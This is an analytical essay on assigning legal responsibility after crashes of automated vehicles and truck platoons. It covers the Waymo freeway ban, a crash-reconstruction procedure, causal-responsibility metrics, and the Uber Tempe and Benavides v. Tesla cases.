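On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Three of its robotaxis had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

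The DMV acted because the Route 101 incidents repeated an earlier problem, even though they had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled its fleet and updated the software. It resumed the service in July, and by November its cars were entering closed lanes again. The DMV noted that this happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action.

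The California DMV's freeway restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo can continue testing with a person behind the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo has also suspended freeway service in other states, which the California order does not require.

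If a human driver enters a closed lane, the police can fine them, and a court may eventually take away their licence. Other drivers are unaffected, since they did not make the mistake. Waymo's cars all run the company's software, so a weakness in one car is a reason to suspect the rest. Restricting the whole fleet is therefore a reasonable equivalent to suspending one person's licence.

The order shows how licensing can work before a construction worker is hit and without proof of which engineer wrote the faulty rule. It made the company, which can change the software, responsible for fixing the problem. Firlej and Taeihagh would call this indirect control, exercised through design and testing.

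A regulator could use the same power over a platoon. If the second truck repeatedly closed in on merging cars, the regulator could ban short following distances near junctions while letting the trucks drive elsewhere. Disciplining the lead driver would not change the rule that sets the second truck's following distance.

### Whether liability needs control

Calvert and colleagues object that naming a liable person in advance is often unreasonable when that person plainly lacked control. Their objection is strong against a law that holds the driver of a following vehicle responsible for an emergency stop.

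A defender of liability can reply that paying for harm is different from deserving blame. A German haulier whose second truck injures a motorist must pay even if it maintained the truck perfectly. Without assigning blame, the law places the cost on the party that profits from the truck and can insure against the risk, rather than on a motorist who happened to be nearby.

Naming the responsible party in law before deployment works for compensation. It would be wrong to leave the motorist unpaid while philosophers and engineers worked out whether anyone had meaningful control. Naming that party also removes one reason for keeping a person in the second truck, because an insurer can pay whether or not the cab is empty.

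But the reply is weaker for deterrence. If the haulier's insurer pays and never pursues the developer, the developer has little reason to change a bad following rule. The German parliamentary research service considers the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the largest remaining liability problem in bringing such vehicles to market. Higher premiums may eventually lead hauliers to choose better software, but only if insurers can tell which software caused the crashes.

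Compensation also does not give the family an explanation. A settlement can make one less likely if it ends the dispute before anyone examines the software. A regulator with the power to investigate, as well as to restrict a fleet, addresses this problem better than a liable individual who does not know what happened.

The Delft argument is strongest where the law holds individuals liable. Germany's presumption that a driver is at fault could be hard on someone in a level 3 vehicle following 0.3 seconds behind a truck. To escape liability, that person would have to prove that even a careful driver would not have had time to act. Lawmakers could remove the presumption for events that happen faster than the system's guaranteed warning time, and leave the keeper's liability in place so that the victim still receives compensation.

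Criminal law needs a stricter limit, because insurance can pay damages but cannot spare a convicted person from prison. A lead driver who ignores a closed lane, or a supervisor who approves a manoeuvre without looking, can fairly be prosecuted, but a person should not be prosecuted merely because the law had to name someone as the driver.

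## Reconstructing a crash and tracing it to people

A prosecutor deciding whether to charge a platoon's lead driver needs to know what the driver and the software did, and what other people had arranged months earlier. Most of the evidence about a lone truck's crash is in the cab, but after a platoon crash it is spread across several trucks' computers, the offices of companies that may soon sue each other, and perhaps a remote centre.

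### Six steps from the wreck to a judgement

The procedure below combines ordinary crash investigation with the Delft group's tracing condition, under which investigators look for people who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

1. Secure the records. Trucks overwrite old data as they drive, and an update can replace the software that was running, so investigators should copy both before anyone restarts the vehicles.
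2. Align the clocks, so that events in different trucks fall in the right order.
3. Establish who or what had control at each moment. Steering, speed and the choice of manoeuvre need separate answers, because a person may have had one while software had the others.
4. Ask what each person knew at that moment and what they could have done in the time left.
5. Follow the earlier decisions. Someone chose the headway, the handover rule, the training and the number of remote staff, and had some evidence when choosing.
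6. Judge fault.

Assigning fault comes last because investigators who judge early tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls. If they start from a following driver's failure to steer, they may never ask why that driver had so little time to react.

### The records and the rules on keeping them

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Speed, braking, steering force and sensor detections | Whether a person or software moved the truck, and what the software had detected |
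| Radio messages, as sent and as received | Whether a follower learned of the leader's manoeuvre, and when |
| Handover requests and the driver's response | How long the driver had |
| Remote sessions, including the video and its delay | What a remote agent could see when giving advice |
| Software versions and settings | Which headway and braking rules were in force, and who approved them |
| Training, shift and staffing records | What the company had prepared people to do |

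Investigators need the radio logs from both ends, because they can't tell from the receiving truck's log alone whether a message was lost or never sent.

Current rules require only some of this. The US federal rule on event data recorders specifies what a recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one, and it applies only to vehicles up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes), which excludes heavy trucks. It has long required five seconds of data before a crash, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, has decided to increase this to 20 seconds in future vehicles. At 20 metres per second, five seconds covers only the last 100 metres, so the recording may start after the driver first saw a lane closure. The European Union has required recorders in new types of truck since January 2026 and will require them in every new truck from January 2029.

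These recorders typically save data after a sudden change of speed. If a lead truck swerves around an obstacle and drives on while the truck behind crashes, the lead truck's recorder may save nothing about the swerve.

Rules on automated driving require other information. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a log of each activation, deactivation and takeover request. For driverless vehicles, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to store much more, including the software version, the delay on the data link, any approval of a manoeuvre and any commands or information the vehicle received from outside. The duty applies to near misses and unplanned swerves as well as crashes. But it covers only vehicles with an autonomous driving function, so it excludes a conventional first truck with a person at the wheel.

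All these rules apply to each vehicle separately. Trucks from three manufacturers may sample data at different rates and keep radio messages for different periods, and decoding their records may require each maker's own tools. A haulier could close much of this gap by contract. Before letting a truck join the group, it could require that any truck that crashes, swerves or requests a takeover use the existing radio link to signal the others to save their last few minutes of data.

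### Putting several trucks on one clock

If two trucks' clocks differ by half a second, an investigator will misplace one truck by 10 metres if it is travelling at 20 metres per second. The clock difference can also reverse the apparent order of a swerve and a handover request.

Radio messages can correct the error if both trucks logged when they sent and received them. Suppose the lead truck sends a message at time *a* on its own clock, and the second truck receives it at *b* on its clock. The second truck replies at *c*, and the lead truck receives the reply at *d*. If messages take equally long in both directions, the second truck's clock is ahead by

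((*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *d*)) ÷ 2

With *a* = 100.00, *b* = 100.52, *c* = 100.60 and *d* = 100.12 seconds, the difference is (0.52 + 0.48) ÷ 2, or 0.50 seconds. The investigator subtracts half a second from every entry in the second truck's log. Satellite time would make this correction unnecessary, but some platoons have no satellite signal in tunnels.

### The work-zone crash, step by step

The hypothetical roadworks crash described by Calvert and colleagues in 2021 is good for practising the procedure. The lead driver swerves past the barrier late, and the second truck's software prompts its driver to take over with 30 metres left. At 20 metres per second, that gives the driver 1.5 seconds.

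| Moment | Operational control of the second truck | What investigators should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The drivers see the roadworks | Its software | Had anyone told the drivers whether the trucks could change lanes by themselves? |
| The lead driver waits | Its software | What had training led the lead driver to expect? |
| The lead driver swerves | Its software | When did the second truck receive the manoeuvre, and when did the software determine that it could not follow? |
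| The software requests a takeover | Passes to its driver | Did the software brake while it waited for an answer? |
| The truck hits the works | Its driver, in name | Could anyone have steered a heavy truck clear in that time? |

Calvert and colleagues write that the following drivers had noticed the roadworks as well as the leader had, but kept monitoring because the lead truck had control of the platoon. This complicates the usual view that they were simply victims of a late takeover request. A driver who sees a closed lane 200 metres away has 10 seconds to act at this speed, so the second driver might have taken the wheel well before the request. Whether that driver should have done so depends on the instructions. If the company had told following drivers to leave manoeuvres to the leader, waiting was reasonable.

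The distances also need checking. Suppose the lead truck began to swerve 30 metres before the barrier. If it was 16 metres long and the second truck followed 12 metres behind, a headway of 0.6 seconds, the second truck was still 58 metres from the barrier, with 2.9 seconds left. For the request to come at 30 metres, the software must have issued it 1.4 seconds after the swerve began. Either that delay is part of what went wrong, or the story uses the first truck's position for the second truck. In a real crash, investigators could use the aligned logs to determine which.

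Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody had meaningful human control, although somebody or something always had operational control. The lead driver misunderstood what the system would do. The following drivers monitored as they should have but could not act in time. Calvert and colleagues also conclude that the designers did not control the trucks, because they had built the system for a particular operational design domain and the trucks had left it.

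According to the article, the drivers already lacked the capacity before the crash, though perhaps nobody had noticed. Regulators could therefore find the same fault by inspecting a platoon on an ordinary day.

### Why the designers should not escape so easily

The reasoning about the designers is the least convincing part of the analysis. The designers set the limits of the operational design domain and chose what the software does when the truck reaches them. Roadworks are common on motorways, so a truck following others along one will encounter them. If leaving the domain were enough to clear the designers, a company could reduce its responsibility by defining a narrower domain and handing every difficult situation to the driver.

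Other parts of the same article support a stricter verdict. Calvert and colleagues write that software leaving its domain should deal with the situation "to the best of its ability" and not take a hands-off role. They ask for a fail-safe procedure that keeps a truck driving safely outside its domain, and they warn that an emergency stop or a move to the hard shoulder will not always be possible. They also report that drivers may need between 6 and 20 seconds to take over. Engineers who knew those figures could see that a takeover request with 1.5 seconds left would fail.

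A rule that made the truck brake might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A truck that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. If it started braking 30 metres from the barrier, it would still hit it, but at 10 metres per second and with a quarter of its original kinetic energy. If the software had started braking 58 metres from the barrier, the truck would have stopped 18 metres short of it. These figures ignore the fraction of a second that air brakes take to build up pressure. Braking could have endangered the third truck, which was following behind, but that truck was on the same radio link and could have braked too.

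One defence is that Calvert and colleagues ask who had meaningful control during the emergency, when a designer could not intervene. A designer might also have lacked the authority to change the handover rule, or might have warned a manager who ignored the warning. These are good reasons to look for the person who approved the rule and ask what evidence they had, but they don't show that nobody in the company controlled the outcome.

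In this story, the strongest case is therefore against whoever approved a handover with no adequate fallback. The haulage company comes next if it failed to explain to the lead driver what the trucks could do. The lead driver may bear some fault for waiting so long, and the second driver bears little unless instructed to take over early.

### Scoring causes with 1/(k + 1)

Several failures contributed to this crash, and computer scientists have proposed ways to measure how much each one mattered. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start with the usual test of whether the outcome would have happened without the act. That test fails when there are several sufficient causes. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, changing any single vote would not have changed the result, even though the votes together caused the victory.

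Their solution is to count the other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. An act that is a cause has a degree of responsibility of

1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of such changes. An act that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides before one more switch changes the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter for the winner scores 1.

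The table applies this to safeguards in a platoon, assuming that every safeguard listed failed.

| What would have prevented the crash | *k* | Score for each failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either an early lane change by the lead driver or automatic braking | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| An early handover request and an alert driver, both together | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Five safeguards that all had to work | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |

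If either safeguard would have been enough to prevent the crash, correcting either failure alone prevents it, so each failure is decisive. If both safeguards were needed, correcting the late request doesn't prevent the crash unless someone also wakes the driver.

The scores do not have to sum to 1 (they total 2 in the top row and 11/6 in the 11–0 election), so a court cannot read them as shares of the damages. They also depend on how the analyst counts failures. If one developer neglected all five safeguards in the bottom row, each failure scores 1/5 when counted separately, but a single decision to neglect safety scores 1, so a careless company would prefer to have the failures counted separately.

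Even simple examples are easy to get wrong. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a responsibility score of 1/2, but removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so by their own definition each should score 1. They also suggest weighting the scores by load size, but this would not separate the two people either, because each load is already decisive.

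### From causation to blame and damages

A high score means that an act was important to the outcome, not that the person did anything wrong. For example, a driver can follow every instruction and still be a decisive cause of a crash.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

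Suppose a following driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the truck will fail to change lanes, and that taking the wheel early would prevent the crash in that case. The degree of blame for waiting is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If the company had taught the driver that the truck often fails at roadworks, the driver might have put the chance at 60%, and the degree of blame would be 0.6. Courts often ask what someone should have known, and Chockler and Halpern allow an analyst to use that instead of what the driver actually believed, in which case an investigator needs the training records as much as the steering data.

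The measure gives designers an oddly low degree of blame unless the analyst considers the whole fleet. If a handover rule causes an average of one crash per million trips, its designer's degree of blame for a crash on any one trip is one in a million. Over a million trips, there is a 63% chance of at least one crash, and the designer's degree of blame for that outcome is 0.63. The larger number is fairer because the designer's decision applied to all million trips.

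American law does not follow these scores closely. Chockler and Halpern cite a standard legal principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, a victim can sometimes recover full damages from one wrongdoer. Richard Wright's NESS test, from legal theory, is closer to the scores. It counts an act as a cause if the act was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the test with his own definition of causation.

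In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility matches, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on automated cars, in which participants blamed the human more when driver and machine both failed. The formula gives both failures the same score if either driver or machine could have prevented the death.

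A measure that sums to 1 is more convenient for dividing damages. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a formula that averages what each party adds to every possible group. Suppose the developer could have prevented a crash with the help of either the lead driver or the road authority, and no other pair could have. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all three parties 1/2, even though the developer belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value gives the developer 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. But the Shapley shares would sum to 1 even if all three had acted with perfect care, so a judge could not rely on them alone to assign damages.

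### Measuring the room that one vehicle leaves another

In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023), George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft develop a measure specifically for traffic. They count the moves a vehicle can make without colliding. If another vehicle's action takes away some of those moves, that other vehicle has some causal responsibility for what happens next.

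Let *e* be the number of safe moves a truck would have if the other vehicle did what the norms of the road expect, and *n* the number it actually has. The other vehicle's score is

(*e* − *n*) ÷ *e*

A score of 1 means that it left the truck no safe move. A negative score means that it gave the truck more room than expected.

The result depends heavily on the expected move. In one of the 2023 examples, a vehicle moves one step towards the vehicle ahead, which is left with five safe moves. If the norm is to stay still, the vehicle ahead would have had six, so the move counts as an imposition and scores 0.17. If the norm is to advance two steps, the vehicle ahead would have had four, so the move counts as a courtesy and scores −0.25. In the roadworks crash, an analyst would have to decide whether the lead driver should have changed lanes early, braked, or left the manoeuvre to the software,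 and much of the parties' dispute would be about that same question.

The original measure also fails when vehicles cause something jointly. Suppose two trucks block the same gap, leaving a merging car one safe move when it would have had four if both had held back. If only one truck had held back, the other would still have blocked the gap, so each truck scores 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) solves this by scoring the trucks together, which gives the pair (4 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75. Chockler and Halpern's formula would also account for the joint cause, giving each truck 1/2 for blocking the gap.

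The paper tests the group measure on a simulated robot that crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot restricts three of them by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure. In further simulations with eight agents, group effects were strongest when the agents crossed aggressively and close together. Platoons keep vehicles close together by design, so an analyst who scored each truck separately could easily miss a joint cause.

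*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) presents a further version that replaces steps on a grid with continuous acceleration. This version still assumes that everyone acts at the same time and can accelerate equally hard in any direction. A loaded truck that copies the truck in front by radio satisfies neither assumption.

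All three versions of the measure can score only people who are physically on the road, so they leave out the person who approved the handover rule. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that its measure ignores past events and what anyone believed. The 2026 paper suggests a more realistic use, which is to search large sets of traffic data for interactions that deserve closer study. A platoon operator could use the measure this way to find near misses, then investigate each one by asking people what they knew.

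### The Uber crash in Tempe

The crash that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how much a good investigation can establish when only one vehicle is involved. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings that year and a final report in 2019.

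The timeline combines the final findings, as Bus & Motorcoach News and Smart Cities Dive report them, with details from *Blind Spot*, a later account of the crash.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected the pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "other", and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 seconds | It planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object |
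| Moments later | It identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised an emergency, but the car only began to slow gradually |
| 0.2 seconds | It alerted the operator, who took hold of the wheel |

The preliminary report had given slightly different times for the detection and the emergency, 6 and 1.3 seconds. But it had also described a system not designed to alert the operator to brake, whereas the later account includes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, the car covered less than four metres in that time, so the alert came too late to help.

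The operator's job was to watch the road, so she had much longer than 0.2 seconds to notice the danger. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. The police concluded that the crash was entirely avoidable, and the NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* identifies her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The investigators then examined the company's earlier decisions. Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and the Volvo's own automatic braking did not work while the software was driving. According to Streetsblog (2019), the NTSB found that the Uber team lacked a formal safety plan, dedicated safety staff and proper operating procedures. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A spokesman said the second person had only handled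 data, but some employees had warned managers that it would be harder to stay alert alone.

Full braking would probably have made a difference even at the last moment. A car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared with 1.2 seconds left would hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h, instead of the 63 km/h in the preliminary report. If either full braking or an attentive operator would have been enough to save her, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a responsibility score of 1 to both the failure to brake and the operator's inattention.

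The criminal outcome divided responsibility much less evenly. In March 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, and some penalty was reasonable. But someone who read only the court record would learn almost nothing about the disabled brakes or the missing safety plan.

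The NTSB had more influence over the wider system. It recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit safety assessments, and that NHTSA keep evaluating them (NHTSA, 2020). Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. These changes came from asking why the car and its operator had both failed, which a guilty plea does not require.

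### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil case in Florida ended with the driver and the manufacturer sharing responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

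The case shows why the early steps of the procedure matter. An expert working for the victims' side recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. The parties also disputed who was in control. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's control of speed. If so, a person and a computer were each controlling part of the car's movement, and knowing whether Autopilot was on would not be enough to establish who controlled what.

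In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down the award against Tesla:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

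The $42.6 million in compensatory damages is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million. The jury did not divide the punitive damages between Tesla and McGee because they are a penalty for Tesla's own conduct. The two awards together left Tesla owing almost $250 million.

Jurors set their percentages by weighing how badly each party behaved, not by measuring causes. If the crash would not have happened had McGee watched the road, or had the car stopped him from misusing the software, each failure has a causal score of 1. Those scores can't serve as the jury's percentages, which have to sum to 100. Another jury could hear the same evidence and choose 20% or 50% without being wrong about what happened.

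Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Its latest entry is a 9 July brief in which the Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to overturn the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, failing that, they want punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million in compensation would be about $128 million.

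Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That is a weak reason to remove the punitive award, because a company with the smaller share of the responsibility can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's claim that Tesla did nothing reprehensible is more relevant, and whether it is true depends on what Tesla knew about how drivers used Autopilot.

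The two cases differ in ways that limit the comparison. The Tempe operator was an employee facing a criminal charge, while McGee was a customer, and the Florida jury was deciding who should pay. Still, the manufacturer's decisions affected the Florida verdict because the victims' lawyers had a reason to investigate them and a court that would hear the evidence. If only the lead driver is prosecuted after a platoon crash, similar decisions could go unexamined.

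### What the Delft review leaves out

In their 2020 review, Calvert and colleagues compared the Tempe crash with two Tesla crashes and found no meaningful human control in any of them. They used the NTSB's preliminary report for Tempe, but relied on police statements gathered by the media for the 2018 Tesla crash in California, whose official investigation was unfinished. The cause of that crash was unconfirmed, and they list the driver's state as unknown in both Tesla cases. Their conclusion that each driver lacked the capacity to monitor therefore rests largely on general research about attention and on the drivers' failure to react in time.

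The review is also hard to reconcile with the same group's later analysis of the roadworks crash. The 2020 review judged that the Teslas failed the tracking condition because they did not brake or swerve for an obstacle, even though people would obviously want them to. In the 2021 analysis, a truck drove into a barrier, but Calvert and colleagues judged that its system still generally responded to people's main reasons because the necessary swerve was outside its design limits. The Teslas were also operating beyond what their software could handle, so the same reasoning should excuse them.

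The 2020 standard is better. A barrier across the lane is a reason to stop whether or not the manual covers it, and the design limits help to explain why the truck didn't stop. Investigators can then ask who set those limits.

Calvert and colleagues usefully widen the search by suggesting that the authorities who approve vehicles could also be responsible under the tracing condition. In the roadworks crash, an approval authority might have seen the handover rule before any truck used it. An investigator should ask whether the developer disclosed the rule and whether anyone tested it with a driver.

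### No platoon crash has yet had this treatment

No published investigation appears to have applied all these steps to a real platoon crash. Platoons are still rare, and most on public roads are trials with few vehicles.

The single-vehicle cases don't cover the hardest parts of reconstructing a platoon crash and assigning responsibility for it. In Tempe, one company had built the software, employed the operator and set the staffing. Investigators of a crash in a mixed platoon might have to get data from three manufacturers, a haulier and a remote centre, then decide whose timestamps to rely on. No court has had to divide responsibility between a lead driver and the person in the truck behind.

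Companies could practise reconstructing a crash before a real one happens. A regulator could simulate a crash involving trucks from different makers, give the logs to investigators who did not design the exercise, and see whether they can establish who had control and who approved each rule. If they cannot, the regulator would learn which records to require before the trucks carry freight.
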